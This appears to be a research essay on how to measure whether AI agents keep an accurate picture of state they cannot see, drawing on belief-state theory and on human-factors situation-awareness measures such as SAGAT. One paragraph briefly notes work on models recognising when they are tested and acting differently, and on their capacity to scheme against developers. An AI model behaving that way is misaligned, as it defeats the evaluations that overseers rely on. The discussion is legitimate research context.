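# Measuring whether AI agents maintain an accurate picture of unobserved state

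## What it means for an agent to have a picture of what it cannot see

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by taking actions and reading their results. Each result shows it a small part of its environment at one moment. The task usually also depends on things the result doesn't show, such as the contents of a file the agent edited an hour ago, the status of a program it left running, or a record that a colleague may have changed since the agent last read it. These make up the unobserved state. The agent's picture is what it takes the current state of its environment to be, right or wrong. Measuring the accuracy of this picture is new for AI agents, but human factors researchers have measured it in pilots, air traffic controllers and plant operators since the 1980s, under the name situation awareness.

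Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer database from an old server to a new one, a job that takes several hundred steps. It must keep track of which copy of the database is live (the one taking new customer orders), whether last night's backup finished, who holds the maintenance lock (a marker that keeps two parties from altering the database at once), and when a copy job it started earlier will end. The agent sees each fact only when it runs a command to check, and the facts can change while it works on other things. If it switches customers to the new server while a colleague holds the lock, or deletes the old copy because it wrongly believes the backup finished, the company can permanently lose orders.

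### The agent loop and its transcript

The program around the model, often called the harness, runs a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends everything back. This repeats until the model replies with a final message, sometimes after hundreds of tool calls. The transcript is the growing record of messages, tool calls and outputs.

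Codex keeps each request to the model stateless, so the model has only what the harness sends it. At every step, the model has to work out the current state again from a record of the past. No register stores a value such as "lock: free" that a program could look up or correct.

That record grows only at the end. Bolin explains that when the working directory changes mid-conversation, the harness appends a new message and leaves the old one alone, because an unchanged beginning lets the server reuse earlier computation. The transcript then contains both messages, and the model has to go by the later one. The harness tracks the working directory, but it doesn't track the maintenance lock. When a colleague takes the lock, the transcript gets no new message, so the line from step 10 that reports the lock free is still there at step 60.

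Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens (the units, often fragments of words, in which it reads and writes) for one call, so a transcript cannot grow without limit. Before the window fills, the harness can replace the older transcript with a shorter summary, a step known as compaction. Codex now does this automatically past a set limit. In Inspect, the evaluation tool of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compaction by the model provider's own method starts by default at 90% of the window. Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, gives another reason to compact, that response quality falls as a conversation grows. In the method it describes, Claude writes the summary itself, and developers are advised to supply their own summarising instructions when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs.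 Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a blunter method, which clears older tool results such as file contents once the context passes a threshold.

For the database agent, a summary at step 200 might record "lock free, copy job running" but omit when the agent saw each. An outsider cannot always detect this omission by reading the summary. The compacted record in Codex, for example, includes an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation.

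### Partial observability and the belief state

Operations researchers and AI researchers formalized this predicament long before language models existed. A problem is partially observable when the agent cannot observe the current state directly and receives only observations that depend on it. The standard reference, *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), starts with a robot in an office building. Its moves sometimes fail, and its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. If it acted on its latest observation alone, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same, so it needs some memory of what it has done and seen.

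The proposed memory is a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible current state given everything the agent has observed and done so far. If the agent computes these probabilities correctly, it can discard its history, because no other detail about the past would improve its estimate of the present.

Updating the belief state takes a prediction and a correction. The agent first rolls its old probabilities forward: for every state the world might have been in, it works out how likely its last action, and whatever else was going on, were to lead to each possible new state. It then weights each new state by how well that state accounts for what it has just observed, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In symbols:

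$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s', a, o)\,\sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

Here $b(s)$ is the old probability of state $s$, and $b'(s')$ is the new probability of state $s'$. $T(s, a, s')$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$, and $O(s', a, o)$ is the chance of observing $o$ once the world is in $s'$. The denominator rescales the new probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with four cells in a row, of which the third is the goal and the only one that looks different. The robot starts out equally likely to be in any of the other three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west, and it does not see the goal. Its probabilities for the four cells are now 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probability that it is in the last cell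 rises to 0.74. The robot has a fair idea of where it is because not seeing the goal is also evidence. In the same way, if the database agent's copy job prints a notice when it ends, every step without a notice is evidence that the job is still running.

Suppose the agent saw that the lock was free at step 10, and that at each later step there is a 2% chance that someone takes it and keeps it. Nothing the agent reads after step 10 is relevant to the lock, so the correction changes nothing, and the prediction multiplies the probability of "free" by 0.98 at every step. That probability falls below one half at step 45 and reaches $0.98^{50}$, or about 0.36, at step 60. By then, an agent that relies on a perfect memory of what it saw is probably wrong about the lock, and improving its memory would not help.

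A new observation would help, but how much depends on how reliable it is. Suppose the agent opens a status page at step 60. The page always shows a free lock as free, but because it refreshes slowly, it also shows a held lock as free one time in ten. If the page shows "free", the probability that the lock is free rises from 0.36 to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.1), or about 0.85, which is still lower than it was at step 10.

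The other facts in the example change in different ways. A finished backup stays finished, so a reading of "finished" from step 10 is still accurate at step 300, whereas a reading of "running" becomes less likely to be true with every step. To keep its picture accurate, the agent needs to remember what it saw and have a sense of how each kind of fact tends to change. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that a complete and correct model of these changes is given. Nobody has such a model for a working company's servers, and the 2% above is an assumption. The belief state is a standard to compare a language-model agent's picture with, and we shouldn't expect the agent to compute the formula internally.

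Kaelbling and colleagues say that acting on only the most probable state is sometimes good enough, but not in general, because a lost robot should act differently from one that knows where it is. In the lock example, "free" is the most probable state both at the moment of the reading and five steps later, when its probability is 0.90. But an agent about to overwrite the database should go ahead right after the reading and look again five steps later, since a one-in-ten chance of colliding with a colleague is too high for an action it cannot undo.

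Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, object to free-form summaries because a summary reduces the whole distribution to one best guess and discards the uncertainty. In their system, one model writes short claims about the environment, each with one of seven labels from "confirmed" down to "unknown". A second model chooses actions from those claims and the latest observation, without seeing the history. They tested the system on text adventure games with two small open models. Average success was 72.8% and 79.3%, against 58.3% and 74.0% for versions that learned to choose actions directly. On cooking tasks, however, the larger model did worse with the claims (69.0%) than without them (75.5%).

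*Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent can keep its whole history and still not know the current state. A long transcript mixes evidence about the past with the agent's own earlier conclusions, and little in it marks which parts still hold. A model that writes down its picture of the current state can still contradict itself, for example by recording a microwave as both open and closed. The paper's system therefore checks every update against the evidence, and it outperformed the alternatives overall on four benchmarks with each of three models. These results mostly measure task completion, so they are good evidence that an explicit picture is useful but much weaker evidence about how accurate the picture was.

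### Situation awareness

Human factors researchers came to the same problem while studying pilots. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still uses Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness and marks three levels in it. Level 1 is the perception of "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and ...". For the database agent, a level 1 question would be who holds the maintenance lock now. Level 2 is the comprehension of what those elements mean, such as whether the company could restore every order if the live server failed this minute. No single command returns that answer, so the agent has to work it out from whether the backup finished, which copy is live and what orders have come in since. Level 3 is the projection of their status into the near future, such as whether the copy job will end before the morning's customers arrive.

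An agent can get every reading right and still fail at level 2. For example, it may know that the backup finished at two o'clock and that orders have been arriving since three, yet treat the data as safe. The belief state covers levels 1 and 3 naturally, since the prediction step can extend into the future. It covers level 2 less well, because which combinations of facts matter depends on the agent's goals, and the update rule doesn't include goals.

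"Situation awareness" is easily confused with "situational awareness", which in AI safety usually means a model's knowledge about itself and its circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. One question in *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* is whether a model can tell if an input comes from its training, from a test or from real use. The concern is that a model that recognises a test can behave differently in it. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, test how well a model reasons about itself, its environment and its deployment, as one of the abilities it would need to scheme against its developers. Either kind of awareness can exist without the other. The database agent could know who holds the lock and still not suspect that the whole migration is an exercise. The spelling doesn't show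 which sense an author intends, since Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, write "situational awareness" but define it as an accurate representation of the external environment together with anticipation of future states, which is very nearly Endsley's concept. It is safest to keep "situation awareness" for Endsley's sense and to mark the AI safety sense wherever it comes up.

Endsley developed her concept for people, and some of its theory does not transfer to agents. In her chapter of Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), she traces much of the difficulty to limited attention and to working memory, from which information fades quickly. An agent's transcript holds the reading from step 10 intact until compaction, but the reading is out of date. Her definition does not depend on attention or working memory, however, and the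 National Academies expect AI systems to need their own situation models that can cope with uncertainty and missing data.

How good a picture we can fairly demand of an agent depends on what it could have known. Richard Pew, in Garland and Endsley, separates the ideal awareness that experts can define at leisure or after the fact, the part of it that a crew member could have obtained, and the awareness the person achieved. Suppose a colleague took the lock at step 31. At step 60 the ideal answer is that the colleague has it, the obtainable answer is "probably taken, about 64%", and an agent relying on its old reading answers "free". Whoever designs the displays, or an AI agent's tools, is responsible for the gap between ideal and obtainable awareness, while the agent is responsible for the gap between obtainable and achieved awareness. Pew allows for human cognitive limits in what counts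 as obtainable, whereas Charles Billings, in the same volume, imagines a perfect observer who has taken in all the available information. Billings's version is closer to the belief state.

Endsley also distinguishes situation awareness, which is a state of knowledge, from the process of gaining that knowledge. One agent can learn who holds the lock from a status command, and another can learn it from a message in the team's chat. Agents that run identical commands can also form different pictures. How often an agent checks the lock is therefore only indirect evidence of what it believes the lock's status is.

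An agent's picture is also distinct from its decisions and results. Endsley cites a study of human error in aircraft accidents in which 26.6% involved a poor decision even though the crew appeared to have adequate awareness. The corresponding failure in agents is called the knowing-doing gap. An agent can also have a wrong picture and succeed by luck. A disoriented pilot at high altitude often comes to no harm, and an agent that is wrong about the lock may finish the migration without incident because the colleague happened to be at lunch. Endsley describes the link between awareness and performance as probabilistic, so the outcome of a migration does not show whether the agent's picture was right.

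Billings argued in Garland and Endsley that situation awareness is an abstraction, and he doubted that anyone could measure it. He also argued that explaining an error by a loss of situation awareness is circular if the error is the only evidence of the loss. But he accepted that investigators can measure what a person knows about particular features of a situation, which avoids the circularity if the evidence of what the person knows is independent of the error. Endsley's procedure, SAGAT, collects such evidence by freezing a simulation, blanking the displays and asking the person about the situation.

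## How the freeze-and-ask method works on people, and how well it has held up

SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, needs a list of questions written in advance and a simulator that the experimenter can stop at any moment. Endsley developed it in the 1980s for fighter cockpits, and other researchers adapted it for control rooms, air traffic control and hospitals. Many other measures of situation awareness exist. Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson (2003), in *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems*, reviewed nine measures for European air traffic management alone. Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, notes that people who test new systems under working conditions still have no standard measure.

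### From the operator's goals to a score

To write the questions, researchers identify the operator's goals, the decisions those goals require, and what the operator must know to make them. They then write questions about that knowledge at all three levels of awareness. This analysis takes a lot of work, and the score doesn't reflect mistakes about facts that no question covers.

Endsley's chapter in Garland and Endsley gives rules for the rest of the procedure. Participants practise first, and three to five trial freezes are usually enough. The experimenter then runs the test, freezing the simulation at random times. In earlier studies where freezes came at fixed times or after particular events, participants worked out the pattern and could prepare. Endsley avoids freezing in the first three to five minutes, while participants are still forming a picture of the situation, and leaves at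 least a minute between freezes. At each freeze the displays go blank. If several people share the simulation, they all answer at the same time and may not talk to each other.

A freeze is too short to cover the whole list of questions, so the experimenter asks a random sample each time. Sampling also prevents misleading results. If a company testing a new fuel display asked pilots only about fuel, they would soon learn to watch the fuel, and their scores would rise while their awareness of everything else got worse. Participants also have to answer questions that seem irrelevant to them, because a pilot who has missed a new enemy aircraft sees no reason for a question about that part of the sky. If experimenters asked only about urgent things, pilots could learn from the questions where to look next.

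Participants should guess when they are unsure, and a wrong guess is penalized no more than a blank answer. Endsley reasons that people also act on default assumptions at work, so those assumptions are part of their picture of the situation. The simulation resumes when time runs out, even if questions remain.

The experimenter scores the answers by comparing them with the values the simulator recorded at the freeze. The simulator holds no value for some level 2 and level 3 questions, so an expert who can see everything supplies the correct answer. An answer is right if it falls within a tolerance, such as 10 miles per hour of the aircraft's true ground speed. Endsley found that 30 to 60 answers per question for each design were enough when the same people tried every design. Averages over that many answers can show that pilots lose track of fuel more often with one display than with another,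 but they are much weaker evidence of what one pilot knew at a given moment.

### A recent example

*Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Tristan Endsley and Clark, 2025) used the method on 31 people, seven of whom had flown an aircraft. They worked on a NASA-designed set of simplified piloting tasks: watching dials and lights, taking over the steering when the autopilot failed, answering radio calls to their own call sign and pumping fuel between tanks. Each person did one 24-minute session with twelve freezes, spaced one and a half to two and a half minutes apart. This pace is faster than Mica Endsley's rule about the first few minutes would allow, though everyone had practised for ten minutes beforehand.

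At each freeze the screen went blank and the participant answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six at each of three levels, drawn at random from a bank of 91. A level 1 question might be whether a certain pump was on. A level 2 question might be whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling, which depends on every pump connected to the tank, and a level 3 question might be whether the tank would drop below its limit in the next 30 seconds. Participants earned money for right answers and lost money for every second that a dial, tank or radio was out of its proper state, so neglecting the task to study for the questions would have cost them money.

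The average score was 4.87 out of 6 per level, where answering by coin toss would average 3. If participants either know an answer or guess blindly, 4.87 corresponds to knowing about 62% of the answers. Scores based on six questions are also noisy, so someone with a constant accuracy of 81% would still typically go up or down by about one question from freeze to freeze.

Smith and colleagues adjusted the scores for question difficulty by subtracting from each result the share of all participants who got that question right. On a question that 90% answered correctly, a right answer scored 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. To reduce noise, they then averaged each person's scores over three successive freezes. However, the resulting score covers about six minutes of work, in which the participant's picture could have changed several times.

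Differences between a person's scores at the three levels are weak evidence that they, say, perceive well but comprehend badly. Fracker (1991) explains why in *Measures of Situation Awareness*. If two scores are correlated, they mostly reflect the same underlying ability, so subtracting one from the other removes what they share and leaves mostly error. A person who gets five questions right at level 1 and four at level 2 may have no particular weakness.

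### Whether the freeze changes what it measures

The main worry about SAGAT has been that people behave differently when they expect to be tested. Endsley examined this with six former fighter pilots, who had flown 2,803 hours on average. Each flew 15 simulated missions against four computer-controlled enemy aircraft. Before five of the missions, the experimenter promised the pilot that the simulation would not stop. Before the other ten, the experimenter said that it might, and in five of those it stopped once, for two minutes, at a random point.

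Over the 90 missions, the three conditions hardly differed in enemy aircraft shot down (F(2, 87) = 0.15, p = .861). The pilots' own losses differed more, but still within what chance would produce (F(2, 87) = 1.53, p = .223). F compares the variation between conditions with the variation within them, and is usually near or below 1 when the conditions make no difference. The pilots died slightly more often when they expected a stop that never came. Afterwards they said the warning was irrelevant to them.

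This is good evidence against a large effect but little evidence against a small one. With 30 missions per condition, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two conditions only if the difference is roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more. The analysis also treated the 90 missions as independent, although they came from only six people. And pilots who expected questions could have scanned their instruments more widely without changing how many aircraft they shot down. Endsley reports that up to three freezes in 15 minutes did no harm in another experiment, but she still advises cautious researchers to run half their trials without freezes.

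She also tested whether answers became less accurate during the pause, and found no sign of this over five or six minutes. If accuracy had fallen, later questions in a long freeze would have been harder than earlier ones. But participants may have stayed accurate either by remembering what they already understood about the situation or by using the pause to work it out.

Fracker distinguishes momentary awareness from reflective awareness. He compares a general on the battlefield with one in an armchair, who may judge the same battle very well but has all the time he wants. A freeze also gives participants time to reflect. A participant who remembers which pumps are on can work out during the freeze that the tank is draining, even if they hadn't realised it while flying. Level 2 and level 3 questions are the most vulnerable to this, and a time limit on answers reduces the problem but doesn't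 eliminate it.

Some workplaces have no simulator to freeze. Endsley mentions a nuclear power study in which researchers filmed a control room, replayed the tapes to people who had not been there, and froze the tapes to ask questions. She points out that nobody knows how much a viewer's awareness of a situation differs from that of someone working in it.

### Asking with the displays on, self-ratings and planted events

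Francis Durso and his colleagues devised the main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). In the air traffic control version, a telephone at the controller's desk rings during work. When the controller picks up, the experimenter reads a question, such as which of two aircraft is lower, and times the reply. The traffic keeps moving and the displays stay visible, so most answers are right, and SPAM measures how long the right answers take. Someone who knows the answer, or knows where on the screen to find it, should be faster than someone who has to search. The time the controller takes to pick up the telephone is a separate measure of workload.

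In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators give ratings after the task instead of answering questions about the situation. They use ten scales, each from 1 to 7, that cover the demands on their attention (such as the complexity of the situation), the attention they had to give (such as spare mental capacity) and how well they understood what was happening (such as the quality of the information). SART is easy to administer and doesn't interrupt the task. But operators who missed something usually don't know they missed it, so they have no reason to lower their rating.

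Researchers can also plant an event in the scenario and see whether the operator reacts, which human factors papers call an implicit measure. In a study by Herbert Bell and Wayne Waag, also in Garland and Endsley, simulated enemy aircraft turned and dived at set distances to break the radar contact of two F-15 fighters. Retired fighter pilots judged the F-15 pilots' awareness from what those pilots did next. Bell and Waag chose this approach because they wanted a measure that would work in ordinary training, including in real aircraft. But a scenario can hold only a few planted events before it stops resembling normal work.

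Smith and colleagues sought an even less intrusive measure by trying to predict freeze scores from brain activity, eye movements, heart rate, breathing and sweating. Using all six sensors, their best method explained 41% of the variation in total scores not used to fit it. Because they fitted the method to freeze answers, any flaws in those answers would also affect its predictions.

### Four methods on the same twelve controllers

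*Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic* (Durso, Hackworth and colleagues, 1999), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tried all four methods on the same twelve air traffic control instructors, who averaged nearly 19 years in the job. Each instructor handled traffic in five half-hour simulations. Two contained planted errors, such as a pilot repeating an instruction wrongly. The researchers used SAGAT, SPAM and SART in the other three, varying which method they paired with which traffic. For SAGAT and SPAM, they asked six questions per scenario, three about the present and three about the future.

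The researchers judged performance in two ways. An expert watched each controller and filled in a standard rating form, and afterwards counted the control actions still needed to get every aircraft out of the sector. A low count meant the controller had worked efficiently. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in each result they could predict from the awareness measure and the controller's own workload ratings together.

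| Method | Variation predicted in the expert's marks | Variation predicted in actions remaining |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | 14% | 74% |
| SPAM | 53% | 13% |
| SART | 35% | 27%, partly in the wrong direction |
| Planted errors, controller working alone | 69% | 29%, from workload ratings only |

No method did best on both. The exact percentages are also unreliable, because the study had only twelve people and used a stepwise procedure with a lenient threshold to pick the predictors that fitted best. That makes the fit look better than it would be on new controllers.

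The most important finding for anyone writing questions is that, in the SAGAT scenario, controllers who answered more questions about the future correctly left fewer actions undone, while those who answered more questions about the present correctly left more. The four controllers who did well on the present and badly on the future left an average of 24 actions undone, compared with eight for the two with the opposite pattern. Durso and colleagues suggest that attention to the present can come at the expense of the future. If so, combining all the answers into one score can hide both effects, and a test with questions only about the present could rank the less efficient controllers first. The groups are tiny, but an earlier chess study by Durso and colleagues points in a similar direction. Questions about the current position separated novices from better players, but only questions about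 the future course of the game separated masters from intermediates.

The planted errors were the least consistent measure. Controllers caught 50% of them when working alone and 54% with a partner, but those who caught more in one condition did not tend to catch more in the other (correlation -0.18). Neither the questions nor the self-ratings predicted how many errors a controller would catch alone.

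### How the measures compare elsewhere

In *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, Salmon, Stanton and colleagues compared freeze questions, self-ratings and interviews about critical incidents in a military planning task. Only the freeze scores correlated significantly with performance, and the three methods' scores did not correlate with each other. They conclude that the methods measured different things. They also describe an earlier experiment in which controllers used a traditional and an enhanced display. Scores on SAGAT, the freeze method, differed between the displays, while SART self-ratings and questions asked during live work showed no significant difference. The total SAGAT score did not correlate with performance, although some individual questions did.

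The largest comparison of SAGAT and SPAM is Endsley's 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. She found that the two methods predict performance about equally well, but SAGAT more often detects a difference between conditions, and SPAM is more likely to disturb the task. Endsley invented SAGAT, so an independent analysis would be welcome, but her result about sensitivity agrees with the controller experiment that Salmon and colleagues describe.

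Self-ratings do badly in nearly all of these comparisons. Salmon and colleagues cite a study of fighter pilots that found no correlation between SART and SAGAT. In the display experiment, controllers who answered more level 2 and level 3 questions correctly tended to rate their own understanding lower. SART scores tend to correlate with workload ratings, so they may partly reflect how hard the task felt. Bell and Waag's study of 238 F-15 pilots shows that the problem is more with self-rating than with rating in general. Supervisors and fellow pilots agreed closely about who had good awareness, with correlations of about 0.9, but the pilots' ratings of themselves correlated with those judgements at only 0.45 to 0.57. Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis also found that subjective and objective measures diverge.

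SAGAT's record is also uneven, because every field needs a new set of questions, and good results in fighter cockpits do not carry over to the new sets. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*, a systematic review, covers several hospital versions. Internal consistency, the degree to which scores on the questions in a set rise and fall together, was 0.64 for one version and 0.76 for another. In a third, awareness scores accounted for about half of the variation in teamwork ratings. The reviewers rated the evidence for all three results as very low quality.

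### Memory, and knowing where to look

Critics object that blanking the displays turns a test of awareness into a test of memory. Durso and colleagues note that controllers are sometimes surprisingly poor at SAGAT questions about information that would normally be in front of them. Failing to recall a call sign doesn't show that a controller has lost track of the traffic, because they could normally read it off the screen in a second.

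Endsley answered the point about memory in 2015, arguing that her critics treat awareness as whatever fits into working memory, whereas experienced operators rely heavily on long-term knowledge of how such situations work. Her finding that people can still report what they knew five or six minutes into a freeze supports her, since unaided working memory would lose much of a complicated scene in that time. The finding shows that a freeze doesn't destroy what people knew, but it doesn't show that they needed to hold each fact in their heads before the freeze.

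Durso's group builds on that second point, arguing that good awareness sometimes means knowing where to find a fact, and that SPAM gives credit for this while SAGAT does not. Endsley replies in the 2021 meta-analysis that response times are hard to interpret because they depend not only on awareness but also on how busy the operator is and whether the operator trades accuracy for speed.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the operator would look before acting. A controller who knows they have forgotten an aircraft's altitude will glance at the screen, but one who is sure of the wrong altitude has no reason to. SAGAT's scoring rules treat the two alike, since a blank counts as an error and participants should guess when unsure. A low SAGAT score can therefore mean that an operator relies on the displays instead of memory, which may be safe, or that the operator holds false beliefs,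 which is unsafe. Experimenters could distinguish these cases by also asking participants how sure they are.

### Whether awareness belongs to a person

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and others who study teams argue that awareness belongs to the whole system of people, displays and documents. In a control room, one person may follow the fuel, another the weather, and a wall display may show what neither remembers. The room can work well even if each person in it would do badly on a complete list of questions. Salmon and colleagues also point out that freezing such a system is often impractical, because the people may be spread over a wide area and real operations do not stop.

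In her 2015 replies, Endsley argued that a display contains information but is not aware of anything, and that someone still has to perceive and understand that information. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Studying the whole system makes sense if we want to know whether a team and its equipment can cope. But to explain why one operator threw the wrong switch, we need to know what that operator believed, and we can't learn that from a correct value on a wall display the operator never looked at.

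### Circularity and modest correlations

Billings's charge of circularity goes back to John Flach in 1995. It applies most to planted events, because researchers who infer poor awareness from a pilot's slow reaction cannot then use poor awareness to explain that reaction. Freeze questions avoid this problem by providing separate evidence of awareness, and Endsley relied on such direct measurement when she defended the concept in 2015.

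Separate evidence still does not prove that the answers reflect one thing called situation awareness. Gary Reid, in Garland and Endsley, proposes a practical standard from research on mental workload, where the same dispute arose in the 1980s. Under this standard, a measure is trustworthy if it changes in the situations where it should and only in those. When a measure fails, either it or the theory may be at fault, and Fracker adds that a theory is not very useful if several different measures all fail under it. SAGAT has met the standard fairly well, but the idea that all the measures reflect a single quantity has fared badly because they seldom agree.

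Joost de Winter and colleagues had people watch a set of dials and report when a pointer crossed a threshold, and occasionally blanked the screen to ask about the dials. The answers were only weakly related to how many crossings people caught. A gaze score, based on whether people were looking at the right dial at the right time, predicted the number caught much better. However, catching a crossing in that task consists largely of looking at the dial when it happens, so the gaze score had an advantage that it would not have in tasks where the operator must combine facts or plan ahead.

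*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance across a wider range of tasks. This fits the probabilistic link Endsley describes. Measurement error lowers the observed correlation further, to roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that is not error. If the true correlation were 0.6 and both measures had a reliability of 0.64, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.38.

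A low correlation can also come from the choice of performance measure. In the FAA study, the expert's marks and the count of remaining actions barely agreed, with correlations between -0.47 and 0.14 in the four scenarios that had both measures, so no awareness score could have tracked both closely.

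## Listing what the agent should know and establishing the truth

A freeze question is useful only if its answer matters to the task and the researcher knows the right answer. Human factors researchers choose their questions by identifying the operator's goals, then the decisions those goals require, then the facts needed to make those decisions. Endsley calls this method goal-directed task analysis in *Determining SA Requirements*. Because the list of facts starts from goals, it can include facts that the equipment doesn't show, which a list copied from an operator's displays or an agent's tools would leave out.

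### From goals to facts

Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, did this analysis for the controllers who handle aircraft between airports. They interviewed eight controllers who were teaching at the FAA's academy. Before each interview, they replayed one or two real incidents to refresh the controller's memory. The controllers later corrected the draft, then reviewed the complete analysis. Because experts tend to generalise when they describe their own work, Endsley and Rodgers also compared the draft with videotapes of seven simulated work sessions.

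One of a controller's subgoals is to assess the separation between aircraft, which includes checking whether the vertical separation meets the limit. To do this, the controller needs to know how far apart the two aircraft will be further along their routes (level 3), how far apart they are now (level 2), and each one's altitude, assigned altitude and rate of climb or descent (level 1). The controller also needs to know how accurate the altitude reading is.

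The analysis covers what controllers would like to know, even if no existing equipment could provide it. Endsley and Rodgers left out static knowledge, such as rules and procedures, and did not rank the facts by importance. They argue that a fact can become secondary for a while but never irrelevant, because the controller needs some awareness of it to notice when it becomes urgent. They cite a near-collision between two airliners in which the controller knew about the possible conflict but became absorbed in secondary tasks and stopped following it. One pilot's last-minute manoeuvre avoided the crash but injured 24 people. For the database agent, free disk space is a fact of this kind, because it becomes urgent only when the disk is nearly full.

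### A list written for a machine

Air traffic researchers have since tried to write such a list for a machine, under the name artificial situational awareness (in Endsley's sense, not the AI safety sense). *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* (Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues, 2022) describes AISA, an EU project that defined 57 monitoring tasks for controllers and automated 46 of them. Each automated task has a list of the data it needs and a rule for using them. For example, the system needs an aircraft's route, position, altitude and speed, and the sector's boundary, to decide when a controller should hand the aircraft over to the next sector. It gives a notice when the aircraft is less than two minutes of flight from the boundary.

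Writing a rule this exactly also exposes its mistakes. To check that an aircraft is climbing towards the altitude it has clearance for, the system tests that the aircraft is not at that altitude, is higher than before, and has a vertical speed other than zero. An aircraft climbing above its cleared altitude also meets all three conditions, so the system needs a separate alert for that case.

Samardžić and colleagues compared the system with human controllers on 20 simulated exercises. On four of the five indicators of awareness, the system missed none of 1,418 occurrences, while the controllers missed 27. On the fifth, detecting aircraft on course to come too close, the system missed 10 of 78 and the controllers 16. The comparison favours the system because it counted as aware if it issued a notice, whereas a controller who noticed a deviation but waited more than 30 seconds to correct it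 counted as unaware. The system's only errors were on the fifth indicator, which relied on a trained prediction model. The others mostly applied fixed rules to recorded data.

*Governing the Transition to Action* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes ten requirements for language-model systems that advise controllers. Three follow Endsley's levels. The others include keeping a history, recording where each piece of information came from, reconciling agents that disagree, and monitoring the system's own reliability, for instance by noticing stale data sources. Hildebrandt acknowledges that nobody has validated these requirements yet. Because they describe abilities, a designer would still need a goal analysis to find out which facts the system should know.

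The University of Linz's *AWARE* page describes a later EU project, due to end in November 2026, that adds the controller's intentions and goals to what the machine should understand. Similarly, the database agent should know its colleague's plans, because whether the maintenance lock will be free when the copy job ends depends mostly on what the colleague intends to do with it.

### The list for the database migration

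The database agent's main goal is to move customers to the new server without losing an order. One subgoal is to retire the old copy, and the decision there is whether to delete it yet. This depends on whether the new copy contains every order (level 2), which the agent can work out from how far the copy job has got and how many orders have arrived since it began (level 1). It also depends on whether the company is likely to need the old copy again (level 3). Going through the other subgoals in the same way produces a list like this one:

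| Fact | How it can change | Level 1 question | Level 2 question | Level 3 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database version on the old server | Never during the job | Which version is it? | Can the new server read its data without conversion? | Which version will it be at the switch? |
| End time of last night's backup | Never, once the backup has ended | When did it end? | Which orders would a restore lose now? | How many orders will the backup lack by 9:00? |
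| Live copy | Agent's own action | Which copy takes new orders? | Which copy is safe to overwrite? | Which copy will be live after the agent's next step? |
| Website's connection setting | Agent's own action | Which server does it name? | Does it match the live copy? | Where will orders go if the website restarts? |
| Maintenance lock | Other people | Who holds it? | May the agent alter the database now? | Will it be free when the copy job ends? |
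| Orders since copying began | Other people | How many have arrived? | How far behind is the new copy? | How many will still need copying at the switch? |
| Free space on the new server | Other programs | How much is free? | Is it enough for the rest of the copy? | Will the disk fill before the copy job ends? |
| Copy job | Its own clock | How much has it copied? | Is the new copy complete enough to use? | Will it end before the morning's customers arrive? |
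| Agent's access pass | Its own clock | Is it still valid? | Could the agent still reverse the switch? | Will it outlast the switch? |
| Condition of the backup file | Agent has never observed it | Is the file intact? | Could the company rely on it if both servers failed? | Would a restore tonight work? |

### How facts change out of sight

The second column matters because the right way to answer a question depends on what could have changed the fact since the agent last saw it. In *Ask the World Before Acting*, Song and Cai (2026) separate facts that depend on the agent's own actions from facts that can change independently of them. They point out that an agent's record of its actions helps with the first kind but may be of little use for the second. *Gaia2* (2026), a simulated environment for testing agents, timestamps each event and labels it as caused by the agent, the user or the environment,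 so a researcher can look up what changed a fact and when. A fact can also move from one kind to another. For example, the backup progresses on its own until it ends, and its end time is fixed after that.

Facts that never change test whether the agent still has what it read, since compaction can remove it. Facts that only the agent changes test whether it knows what its actions did. Remembering the command isn't enough, because commands can fail. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a cockpit during aircraft emergencies, and the model cannot directly set whether the engine is running. The engine restarts only if the fuel and ignition controls meet the required conditions, and the model has to read the instruments to find out whether it did. A model that assumes the engine is running because it turned the ignition hasn't checked whether its action worked.

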